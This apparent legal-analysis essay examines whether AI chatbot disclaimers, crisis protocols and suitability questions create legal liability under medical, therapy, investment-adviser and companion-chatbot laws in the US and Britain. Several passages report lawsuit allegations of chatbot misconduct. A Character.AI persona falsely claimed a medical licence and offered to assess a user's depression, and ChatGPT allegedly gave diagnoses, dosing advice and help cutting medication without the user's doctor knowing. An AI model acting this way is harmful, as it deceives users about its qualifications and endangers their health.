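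The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if she could do the assessment herself, to see whether medication might help, and she answered that it was "within my remit as a Doctor". She claimed to have a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration in Britain, and then claimed the Pennsylvania licence.

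Emilie offered to carry out the assessment herself, which distinguishes her offer from the clinical escalation that the companion app's lawyer fears, although the two look similar. If she had told the investigator that she was a fictional character and that he should see a real psychiatrist, the state would have had much less to complain about.

The state does not mention Character.AI's notices in its account of the conversation. It neither concedes that they help the company nor uses them as proof that the company knew it was practising medicine. It also does not need to prove that anybody believed Emilie, because the Act lets the medical board ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without showing that it injured anyone. A company facing such a suit cannot use some of its best defences against a private suit, including that the user never relied on the advice.

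The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* announced that the governor's office was seeking a preliminary injunction, an early order that would apply while the case continued. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that a company spokesperson declined to comment on the suit. Character Technologies' later bankruptcy does not necessarily stop the suit, because bankruptcy law makes an exception for states enforcing their regulatory powers.

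The company's obvious defence is that Emilie is a fictional character written by a user. An actor who plays a surgeon on television doesn't need a licence, and users can see from the banner that Emilie is fictional too. The state could reply that a television surgeon doesn't ask viewers about their symptoms and then offer to assess them. It could also point out that it is suing over what the company allows on its service, regardless of who wrote the profile.

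Any company whose characters use professional titles should worry about the state's theory, including the companion app's maker if it lets users create their own characters. The fix is to block those titles and stop characters from claiming licences. The suit gives the company no reason to remove a crisis protocol and some reason to add a notice, though a notice might not be enough.

### The suits against ChatGPT

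The 2026 suits accusing ChatGPT of practising medicine rely more on what the product does. In Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control automatic functions such as blood pressure. It allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and wait for at least eight to ten more dizzy spells before treating his condition as serious. In July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs). He survived, and he says his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the embolism.

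The pastor's account of the disclaimers conflicts directly with the admission argument. He alleges that ChatGPT gave fewer of them as the conversations grew longer. In October 2024, he asked why part of his thigh kept going numb. ChatGPT listed possible causes, told him when to seek care and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025, he asked about the results of a prostate test. ChatGPT interpreted them and offered to help with a treatment plan, but did not advise him to see a doctor.

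He does not treat the October advice as a concession that ChatGPT was practising medicine. His lawyers date ChatGPT's move "into the role of a medical practitioner" to the period when the disclaimers stopped. The October message also helps him because it shows that the same model could give the advice he says it should have kept giving.

A second suit concerns Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes his family's allegation that ChatGPT "engaged in the unlicensed practice of medicine" by recommending doses. The family also sued under the California rule on implying a medical licence. That claim may be harder to win than the allegation about what ChatGPT did, because ChatGPT can give reckless drug advice without implying that it comes from a licensed doctor. The family's lawyer said in a Tech Justice Law press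 release that ChatGPT never gave "even the most basic warning" that the combination of substances could be fatal.

In October, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death from a seizure. Their central allegation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, is that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

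Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, adds that by 2025 Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT and had told it she saw it as a friend. In an exchange about an antidepressant, she asked whether they could cut the pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT answered that she could "absolutely do that" and called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told the New York Times they had never heard the term.

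A sentence advising Wan to consult her doctor might not have changed much, since she was already asking how to avoid telling the doctor. Refusing to plan the reduction would have protected her better.

Other plaintiffs have made related claims. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treating his mental health problems. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a negligence claim based on California's business code and a claim for negligent undertaking. The Raines did not claim negligent undertaking, but the companion app's lawyer can now cite at least one plaintiff who has.

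An older theory should trouble the lawyer most. McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm, describes a claim that OpenAI effectively practised psychotherapy because ChatGPT used clinical empathy and open-ended prompts to change how users felt. A good companion app does something similar in every conversation, and so does a good friend. If a court accepted the theory, the app would be practising therapy with or without a crisis protocol, and a disclaimer wouldn't protect it. McGuireWoods calls the legal theories in the case untested.

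OpenAI can cite its own disclaimers. In its terms of use, it tells people not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and it launched a health product in January 2026 "to support, not replace, medical care". It could argue that providing information is different from practising medicine, and that websites aren't considered doctors even though millions of people use them to look up symptoms. That defence is plausible for the question about a numb thigh, but much less so for a personal schedule for reducing epilepsy medication. These are still allegations, and the plaintiffs have to prove that the advice caused the harm.

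### What the state bans prohibit

Some legislatures have passed new laws rather than wait for courts to apply the old licensing laws. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven such states as of November: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. "Ban" is a loose word for these laws. A state may prohibit the claim to offer therapy, the service itself or both, and the value of a disclaimer depends on which. The two earliest laws, in Illinois and Nevada, illustrate the difference.

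Illinois forbids anyone to offer, advertise or provide therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" is broad enough that a company advertising lower anxiety would struggle to show that its product falls outside the definition.

The Illinois law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that are open to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. A chatbot's wellness talk is therefore exempt only if it counts as self-help, which is uncertain when the chatbot answers each user individually. The peer support exemption wouldn't cover a chatbot, because the law limits it to people with experience of mental illness or addiction.

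Illinois has no specific exemption for crisis referral. But a helpline number looks more like an educational resource than therapy, and the state seems unlikely to fine a company for displaying one. The lawyer might worry more about the rule that licensed therapists may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states", since a suicide detector arguably does that. But that rule governs therapists who use AI with their clients. It doesn't apply to a companion app that isn't offering therapy, and an app that offers therapy without a licensed professional is breaking the law with or without a detector.

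Nevada prohibits an AI company from stating or implying that its system can provide professional mental health care, or that a character in it is a therapist or psychiatrist. It also prohibits the company from offering a system programmed to do what would count as professional care if a human did it. The "psychologist" character's label alone would probably break the first rule, and a banner elsewhere on the screen might not fix that.

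A crisis referral is easier to defend under Nevada's comparison with a human, because volunteers without clinical licences answer many crisis lines and a passer-by can give a stranger the number. The law also allows self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care. This exception should cover some wellness talk, but not an app that works through a user's depression session by session.

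In both states an exemption depends partly on what the product purports to be. A company that left out "not a therapist" for fear that it would count as an admission would be giving up evidence it needs to qualify for the exemption. The notice can't exempt a product that provides therapy, but neither law makes the notice count against the company.

### Why models give fewer disclaimers

If companies believed the admission argument, disclaimers should be disappearing, and in one sense they are. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 medical questions to successive generations of language models and showed 1,500 medical images to models that can interpret them. They then searched the answers for warnings that the AI was not a doctor or a substitute for one.

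| Type of request | Answers with a disclaimer, earliest models | Answers with a disclaimer, 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

The fall is very large, although a search for set phrases can miss unusually worded warnings. The figures also cover single answers, whereas the pastor alleges a decline within one user's conversations. Both declines could be real, but if a model rarely gives disclaimers to begin with, their number can't fall much further.

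The study does not tie the decline to legal caution. MIT Technology Review asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they had reduced the disclaimers on purpose, and both declined to answer. The decline could have followed a lawyer's instruction, or it could be an unplanned side effect of training. Developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and people may well prefer answers that don't keep telling them to see a doctor. The models also tended to give fewer disclaimers as they became better at reading the images, so developers may have thought the warnings were less necessary.

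The disclaimers that remain fit the admission argument poorly. Models were more likely to include one when the question was about mental health, where a company afraid of looking like a therapist should have removed it first. They were less likely to include one for questions about drug interactions and laboratory results, the kinds Nelson and the pastor were asking.

The companies also kept the disclaimers in their terms and policies. OpenAI's terms still include a notice that ChatGPT doesn't replace a professional, and in October 2025 its usage policies barred people from using its services to give tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. If the companies' lawyers had thought a disclaimer was an admission, they would have removed it from those documents first. Instead, it has mostly disappeared from the chatbots' answers, where a user asking about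 medication was most likely to read it.

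## Financial advice and the questions that make it personal

Suppose the companion app's users start asking it about their savings. The engineers propose adding the familiar "not financial advice" disclaimer and having the app ask about income, debts and tolerance for loss before it says anything about investments. The lawyer objects to both safeguards.

The objection to the disclaimer is weak, for much the same reasons as with "not a therapist", but the objection to the questions is much stronger. Asking about someone's finances makes the advice personal, and American law on investment advice mainly covers personal advice.

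### Who is an investment adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires investment advisers, with some exceptions, to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The US Code defines an investment adviser as any person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Securities include shares, bonds and most investment funds. The definition covers written as well as direct advice, and includes people who regularly publish reports on securities for pay.

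Most of these elements are easy to meet. Lemke and Lins (2015) write in *Regulation of Investment Advisers* that "compensation" includes almost any economic benefit, even one from someone other than the client. A monthly subscription should therefore count, and so might a fee from a fund company whose products the app recommends. The Practising Law Institute (2016) explains in a guide for lawyers that advice doesn't have to be the company's main business. A company that mostly sells companionship could still be in the business of giving investment advice.

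The requirement that the advice concern securities excludes more. An app that tells someone to cancel a streaming subscription or pay off a credit card isn't advising on securities, however personal the answer is. But a question about a retirement fund is usually about securities, because the fund holds them.

A company is an adviser if it meets every element of the definition, whatever it calls its service. Adding "not financial advice" to each answer won't exempt it, nor will the phrase turn a company that doesn't meet the definition into an adviser.

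### The newsletter exclusion

The Act excludes the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a US Supreme Court case, the SEC wanted to stop Lowe from publishing investment newsletters. He was not registered, and the SEC had barred him from associating with an investment adviser.

The court agreed that the newsletters met the basic definition, since Lowe sold them and they analysed securities, but it held that the exclusion covered them. It read "bona fide" to mean a genuine publication with disinterested commentary rather than stock promotion, and "general and regular" to mean that Lowe offered the newsletters to the public on a schedule and did not time them to market events. Congress had wanted to regulate people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". Lowe's newsletters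 would stay outside the Act as long as his dealings with subscribers remained "entirely impersonal".

Three justices thought Lowe was an adviser. Justice White pointed out that the definition expressly covers advice given "through publications or writings", and he thought the majority's reading gave those words almost no effect. He agreed with the result only because he believed banning the newsletters would violate the First Amendment. The majority didn't decide that question.

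A chatbot fits the exclusion badly because it replies privately to one person, whenever that person asks, which may well be on the day the market falls. The court's reasoning helps a chatbot company more than the exclusion's wording does. If everyone who asks about index funds gets the same general explanation, the answer is about as impersonal as a newsletter, but that argument fails once the answer depends on who is asking.

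### Disclaimers and hedge clauses

A disclaimer can help a little to keep an answer impersonal. An SEC rule on which of an adviser's staff count as its representatives defines impersonal advice as advice that does not "purport to meet the objectives or needs" of any particular person or account. The word "purport" makes what the company tells users relevant. A notice that an answer is general and doesn't consider the user's circumstances would support the company's position if it were true, but it would be false beside an answer that begins with the user's salary.

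Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), a company that already counts as an adviser is a fiduciary, which means it must act in the client's best interest and may not put its own interest first. The adviser and client can agree on how much the adviser will do, such as preparing a single financial plan or continuously managing a portfolio. But the client can't waive the duty itself, and a contract term stating that the adviser "will not act as a fiduciary" is inconsistent with the Investment Advisers Act.

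Advisers often try to limit their liability with a hedge clause. A typical one, quoted in Katten's *Are Hedge Clauses Valid* (2025), makes the adviser liable for losses only if it caused them through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach of fiduciary duty. The SEC thinks there are "few (if any)" circumstances in which an adviser may use a hedge clause to escape liability to a retail client for claims the client cannot waive. It reasons that clients who read such a clause may believe they have no claim and never bring one.

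Advisers have tried to solve this by adding a sentence that says the client keeps any rights they can't legally give up. According to Carlton Fields' *Investment adviser hedge clauses*, the SEC said in an enforcement order against the advisory firm ClearPath that such a sentence would not necessarily protect the adviser. Kitces, a publisher for financial advisers, recommends replacing hedge clauses with terms that define what the adviser will do, what the client is responsible for, and what the risks of investing are.

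"Not financial advice" describes the service and doesn't mention liability, so it isn't quite a hedge clause. But if the companion app's maker were an adviser, a user who lost money might conclude from the phrase that there was nobody to complain to, which is the harm the SEC objects to. The lawyer should worry that the disclaimer might mislead users, not that it concedes anything. A better notice would state a real limit of the product, such as "I can't see your accounts and I don't know when you need this money".

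### One question about a retirement fund

Suppose a 63-year-old woman has $200,000 in a retirement fund, 80% of it in shares. She plans to retire next year and withdraw $20,000 a year, and she owes $15,000 on credit cards. The market has been falling, and she asks whether to move the fund out of shares.

A chatbot that asks her no questions might answer that share prices have tended to recover over long periods, that selling after a fall makes the loss permanent, and that people close to retirement often hold fewer shares. All of this is reasonable, but she has to notice for herself that the last point applies to her. If shares fell by another 30%, her fund would lose $48,000, more than two years of her planned withdrawals.

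A chatbot that checks suitability begins by asking a user when she needs the money, what other income she has, what she owes and how large a loss she could bear. It then tells her that she holds more in shares than someone in her position can probably afford to, and suggests moving the money she plans to withdraw next year into something safer. This answer is far better, and it is also plainly advice attuned to her concerns.

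The law requires an adviser to ask much the same questions. The SEC expects anyone advising a retail client to ask, at a minimum, about the client's financial situation, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals. For a comprehensive plan, an adviser generally also needs to know about income, assets, debts, marital status, tax and insurance. The engineers' safeguard is therefore a large part of an adviser's job.

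An agent would also place the trade, selling some of her share funds and buying bonds. In a footnote to *Lowe*, the court listed three facts the SEC had not established about the newsletters, and those facts distinguish the products fairly well.

| Fact the SEC had not established | Chatbot that asks nothing | Chatbot that checks suitability | Agent that places the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual exchanges about investments | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
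| Power to make decisions for the customer | No | No | Yes, unless she approves each trade |
| Authority over the customer's money | No | No | Yes, within any limits she sets |

The footnote isn't a formal test, and the court did not say how many of these facts would make somebody an adviser. But because the court thought Congress was mainly regulating personalised advice, the chatbot that checks suitability could easily be covered even if it never handles anyone's money.

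The lawyer is right about the suitability questions' likely legal effect, but "admission" is the wrong word for it. The questions change what the financial app does, much as automated risk screening changed the status of the peer-support forum in the MHRA's example. A suicide detector, by contrast, is at most evidence about what the companion app is.

Still, the lawyer's remedy of asking no questions doesn't reliably keep the answers impersonal. The woman may volunteer that she is 63 and retires next year, and a language model will normally use that information. The company would have to make the model ignore such details, which would be hard to do reliably and would make its answers worse.

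The company has even less reason to leave out the questions when its product is an agent. If the agent decides what to sell and carries out the sale, the company has a weak claim to be a mere publisher, whether or not the agent asked about her debts. Omitting the questions would therefore probably not keep the company outside the Act. An adviser that doesn't find out about its client's circumstances also breaches its duty of care.

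Intermediate designs are also possible. The chatbot could show every user the same short guide, saying that anyone who needs the money within five years should think about holding fewer shares and anyone with expensive card debt should consider paying it off first. The woman would have to apply the guide to herself, but it would at least show her the right questions. Or the chatbot could ask when she needs the money and use a worrying answer only as a reason to stop and refer her to a registered adviser. It would then be asking a personal question without giving personal advice on any security. *Lowe* doesn't address a case like that, though a company could argue with some force that Congress did not set out to regulate referrals.

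### Account-linked chatbots

In May 2026, OpenAI launched a real product similar to the chatbot that checks suitability. *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets paying users in the United States link their bank and investment accounts. ChatGPT can then see their balances, transactions, investments and debts, and remember goals they mention. It cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts.

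The company writes that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for professional financial advice". Later on the same page, it says that a helpful answer has to account for a person's "income, spending, balances, debts, goals, and timing". The SEC expects an adviser to find out much of the same information.

OpenAI shows the difference that linked accounts make by asking ChatGPT twice for a plan to save slightly more money over the coming months. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT gives a general list that includes cutting takeaways and automating transfers. With them, it cites the user's $110,000 salary and the roughly $1,620 spent on restaurants and drinks since February, proposes a limit of $450 a month, and estimates possible savings of about $705 a month.

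This is very personal advice, but none of it concerns securities, so the Advisers Act probably doesn't apply. The Act would be much more relevant if the same user asked whether to sell a fund. Someone could then make a serious case that OpenAI is an adviser, because it charges for the service, can see the user's investments, and says that people come to ChatGPT with investment questions. OpenAI could answer that ChatGPT provides information for users to weigh and tells them to seek professional advice elsewhere.

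There is little evidence that developers leave out "not financial advice" because they fear making an admission. The page is some evidence against that explanation, since OpenAI put a disclaimer on the product for which the fear would be most reasonable. The study that found medical disclaimers disappearing from chatbots' answers did not examine financial questions, and even for medicine it could not connect the decline to legal advice.

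Other companies have launched similar products. The Next Web reports that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, added links to bank and brokerage accounts the day before OpenAI did. Cohen (2026) reports in *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* that Anthropic followed in November. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their tools are read-only and can't move money. Meta's agent, Muse, can pay for online purchases by card but asks the user to approve each one.

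These limits protect users from expensive mistakes. They also help a company avoid what makes the trading agent hardest to defend, which is its authority over the customer's money and its power to decide for her. A cautious lawyer and a cautious engineer would give the same advice here, because an approval button protects the user and also makes the product look less like a professional managing someone's affairs.

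Robinhood, a brokerage, began letting retail investors trade through AI agents in May, while Charles Schwab's chief executive says the firm is blocking "rogue" agents from its clients' accounts. Because the legal position of such agents was unclear, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman to explain the agency's view. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes their concern about brokers' responsibilities and "the accountability of AI developers".

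### Help that British firms held back

British financial firms, though not AI developers, provide better evidence that fear of a legal category can make companies less helpful. British law separates general guidance from regulated advice, usually by whether a firm has made a "personal recommendation". Regulation Tomorrow's *HM Treasury and FCA joint discussion paper 23/5* (2023) describes a proposal to give firms more certainty about how much they can do without making one.

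The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these firms, writes in *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) that they are "wary" of giving customers specific help "in case it crosses the boundary into advice". Hogan Lovells' *What is the aim of the Advice Guidance Boundary Review?* describes firms that want to warn customers about potential harm but may believe they would have to give advice to do it. This example is even closer to the admission argument, since a warning is a safeguard and the firms are thinking about withholding it because it might make them advisers.

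In August 2023, the FCA responded with examples of help that firms could already offer without giving regulated financial advice. That suggests it thought some of their caution was unnecessary.

It is harder to tell how much help the fear prevented. The FCA reports that only 9% of adults received regulated advice on investments or pensions in the year to May 2024, and estimates that the market underserves about 23 million people. But many of those people may find advice too expensive or not want it, so the figures don't show why they go without it.

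Some consumer groups distrusted the industry's account. The Financial Inclusion Centre's *HM Treasury/ Financial Conduct Authority DP23/5 Advice Guidance Boundary Review* argues that firms wanted to move the boundary between advice and guidance to limit their liability and sell more. Firms do stand to gain if people believe that the law prevents them from helping customers. Which?, a consumer organisation, thought the authorities had not presented enough evidence of harm to justify such a large change.

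The remedy, called targeted support, creates a category between guidance and full advice. A firm defines a group of customers who share a financial need and some characteristics, then designs a suggestion suitable for that group. The firm can make the suggestion to a customer who belongs to the group without assessing the customer's whole situation. The FCA planned for the rules to take effect on 6 April 2026.

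A pension provider might define a group of customers who plan to start withdrawals within two years and hold more than 70% of their pension in shares. It could ask the woman with the retirement fund two or three questions and, if she belongs to the group, suggest a lower-risk fund. It would not need to know about her marriage, tax or insurance. The rules stop firms from defining groups in as much detail as a full adviser would consider.

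The firm also has to label the service as targeted support, explain its limits and tell her which shared characteristics the suggestion depends on. She would know that the firm had not considered her credit card debt, which might be more urgent. The FCA accepts that trade-off because it expects targeted support to reach far more people than full advice does. It estimates that firms could offer targeted support to at least 18 million people within a decade.

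The targeted support rules directly address the admission argument's fourth premise, that no design can protect users without sending the legal signal. Lawmakers changed what the signal means, so that a firm can ask a few protective questions without taking on all the duties of an adviser. But only firms the FCA has authorised for targeted support can use the rules, so the companion app's maker would first have to become a regulated financial firm.

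### General chatbots in Britain

The companion app's maker may not need targeted support if British law doesn't treat the app's answers as regulated advice. In a March 2026 report on the limits of its powers, the FCA said that people who use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude for financial decisions "aren't receiving regulated advice". But it said a language model deployed specifically to provide financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter" of regulation.

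The FCA's contrast depends on what a product is set up to do, which gives the lawyer some support. A companion app that answers an occasional question about pensions looks like a general tool, while one that runs through a structured set of questions about income, debts and tolerance for loss looks more like a tool for giving financial advice. OpenAI's finance feature is available only in the United States. If the company launched it in Britain, it would find it hard to describe the feature as general-purpose.

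The FCA concluded that general chatbots fall outside the rules. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", and tested it by asking several widely available models for financial advice. If the rules depend on whether somebody receives a personal recommendation, it is not obvious why the same words should count as advice from one chatbot and not from another.

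The FCA may reconsider how general-purpose chatbots are regulated. One of its executive directors led the review it published in July, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review recommended that the FCA study the effects of these chatbots within three to six months, but did not recommend extending regulation to them. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* says the FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend a change in the law to the government, or leave things as they are.

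The review also found that more than a quarter of British consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise the usual protections don't apply (Insurance Journal, 2026). Customers of a regulated firm can generally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and a compensation scheme may cover them if the firm fails. Someone who follows a general chatbot's advice has neither protection. A disclaimer that explained this would be more useful to them than the familiar "not financial advice", which omits it.

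## Laws that require a safeguard or limit what it proves

Britain's targeted support rules permit protective questions, whereas some American states require crisis protocols. Twelve states have laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer those users to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

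A company covered by one of these laws can't lawfully follow the advice of the companion app's lawyer. The laws also weaken the fourth premise of the admission argument, that no design can protect users without sending the legal signal, because adding a feature that the law requires reveals little about a company's purpose.

### What a compulsory feature reveals

A feature is evidence of a maker's purpose only if makers with that purpose are more likely to add it than makers without it. To use invented figures, suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an app's maker intends it as therapy, and suppose 90% of therapy apps and 30% of entertainment apps have a suicide detector. Finding a detector triples the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, so the chance rises to 25%. If the law then requires every app to have a detector, both percentages become 100%, and finding one leaves the chance at 10%.

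This protects only the features that the law requires. A regulator can still ask why a company chose to add anything else, such as a depression questionnaire. The protection extends somewhat beyond the twelve states because most apps have a single nationwide version. A regulator in Ohio, which isn't one of the twelve, would struggle to tell whether a company built its detector for Ohioans or to comply with California law.

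Legislators also seem not to have considered a crisis protocol a claim to provide therapy. According to Tobey and colleagues, several of the twelve laws prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be a mental health professional. If a crisis protocol were such a claim, those laws would both require and prohibit it. The contradiction would be even clearer in Connecticut's law, which requires a crisis protocol but also bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of "offering mental health services", with narrow exceptions.

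Even when a law requires a safeguard, what a company knows about its users can still become public. Washington will require companies to publish how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. From July 2027, companies in California must report the same figure to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post it online. These laws require the kind of record the lawyer wanted to avoid, one showing that the app attracts suicidal users.

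### Three statutes compared

California's law is SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), and Washington's is HB 2225, *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (Washington State Legislature, 2026). New York's crisis duty is in *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025). The related definitions and penalties are in *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025), a copy in an archive of AI laws.

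| | California | New York | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | Already in effect | January 2027 |
| Products covered | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters | Chatbots with human-like replies that can sustain a relationship |
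| Crisis duty | A protocol to keep suicide and self-harm content from users, with a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with a referral | Reasonable methods to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders; a referral; measures against content that encourages or describes self-harm |
| Who can sue | Anyone a violation injures | The attorney general | The attorney general and anyone a violation injures |
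| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages, which a court may increase up to threefold |

All three laws classify a product by the relationship it offers, so they would still cover the companion app if its developer removed the crisis detector. New York's definition is the easiest to avoid because a system must have all three listed features to qualify. A company could stop its app from asking unprompted emotional questions and argue that the law no longer applies.

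California's definition can cover much more. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill that uses the same definition, counts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots. An association of broadband companies objected that the definition was too broad and asked for New York's instead.

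A small company might reasonably prefer the cheapest safeguard, a fixed helpline link on every screen, but the link alone does not satisfy these duties. New York and Washington expressly require detection. California requires a referral "if the user expresses" suicidal thoughts, and a company can hardly comply without looking for such messages.

The penalties can also exceed what a small company saves by leaving out a safeguard. In the invented example used earlier, a small app saved $20,000 a year by leaving out the detector. In New York, two days of the maximum penalty would cost it $30,000. Unlike California's law, Washington's has no fixed minimum award, but the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that a court can also issue an injunction and order the company to pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

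### When the mandate sounds clinical

Some of the statutory wording could revive the lawyer's fear. California requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and measuring a symptom sounds like something a clinic does. Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, goes further by requiring companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how a chatbot responds if a user remains suicidal after receiving the helpline details (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). The law requires "additional intervention" then but doesn't define it, so a company can't be sure whether it has to do more than repeat the referral.

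A state can't change the federal definition of a medical device, so the FDA could in principle object to a feature that Oregon requires. A company can probably satisfy both Oregon and the FDA. The FDA lets a wellness product suggest seeing a professional if the notice contains no diagnosis or clinical threshold, and Oregon's requirement concerns the expertise behind the response. A psychiatrist could help design the protocol without the app telling a user that it has found severe depression.

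Hanson knows of no widely validated and highly accurate way to predict suicide or self-harm outside clinical settings. A company therefore has to choose a method without knowing whether the regulator will accept it as evidence-based. A plaintiff who challenges the choice can cite the statute as well as the ordinary law of negligence.

### What the laws leave open

None of the three statutes provides that compliance is not an admission, or that a crisis protocol does not turn a product into health care. California's SB 243 preserves every other legal duty, so a company that fully complies with it can still face a product liability suit, and the law does not stop the plaintiff from telling the jury about the protocol.

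A California bill, AB 1988, comes closer to answering the lawyer. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026) reproduces the April version. When a user first expressed a credible intention or desire to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would give the 988 number and warn that a second such message within 72 hours would pause the conversation. After a second message, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the user's messages and decided what to do. An earlier draft had a 20-minute pause with no human review.

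The bill includes a legislative finding that companion chatbots "are not suitable to perform diagnosis, crisis counseling, or risk assessment". It would also forbid the chatbots to tell users about their own level of risk. Yet it would require companies to detect messages about suicide and act on them, so its drafters must have thought that recognising such a message differs from assessing a patient. Another finding describes most contacts with crisis lines as "brief, nonclinical", which would help a company argue that suggesting a call to 988 isn't recommending a clinical action.

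A plaintiff could use the same finding against a company whose chatbot kept counselling a suicidal user, since the legislature would have declared chatbots unsuitable for that work. The bill reached the state Senate on 21 May (CalMatters, *AB 1988*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed child-safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

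Other proposals would give companies less protection. A New York bill on chatbots and licensed professions, which passed the state Senate in May, would limit what operators can disclaim, according to the law firm Dechert. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) identifies a few measures that would make companies liable for certain harms to minors and bar them from disclaiming that liability. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), so one of them may still contain a clause protecting safeguards.

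### Utah's defence

Utah has the law in force that comes closest to such a clause. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) created an affirmative defence for suppliers of mental health chatbots accused of practising without a licence or of unprofessional conduct. The supplier has to prove that it qualifies.

To qualify, a supplier must write a policy, file it with the state and follow it. The policy must state the chatbot's intended purposes and limitations, and describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists in development, follows clinical best practices, and responds in real time when somebody is in acute danger. The supplier must also test whether the chatbot poses a greater risk to users than therapy with a licensed professional would, and keep records of the underlying models, the training data and its safety work.

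The companion app's lawyer would consider almost every item on that list an admission. In Utah, those items help a supplier defend itself against accusations of practising therapy illegally. Under the statute, nothing in the section shall be construed to "recognize a mental health chatbot as a licensed mental health therapist". That clause seems mainly intended to prevent suppliers from claiming a therapist's status. It doesn't stop a plaintiff from arguing that a chatbot was doing a therapist's work, but it confirms that a supplier can adopt clinical safeguards without acquiring that status.

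The defence has two drawbacks for the companion app. It doesn't cover negligence or product liability, so a bereaved family could still sue. It is also written for mental health chatbots, which Utah defines partly by whether the supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that the product can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. A company that calls its app entertainment would be relying on a defence for a kind of product it says it doesn't make. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but this company's lawyer would be very reluctant to file the required policy in advance.

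The definition also excludes software that only analyses what people write in order to connect them with a human therapist. Utah's legislators evidently didn't think that detection and referral alone make a product a mental health chatbot. The exclusion wouldn't cover the companion app, which does much more than refer people, but it is good evidence that the referral doesn't make the app clinical.

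### The Prodigy problem

Congress has dealt with a similar problem before. In the early 1990s, the online service CompuServe carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism that an outside firm wrote and uploaded without CompuServe's review. The developers of a rival publication sued CompuServe over statements they considered defamatory. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court compared CompuServe to a library or bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory item only if it knew or had reason to know about the defamation. The court ruled for CompuServe because it met neither condition.

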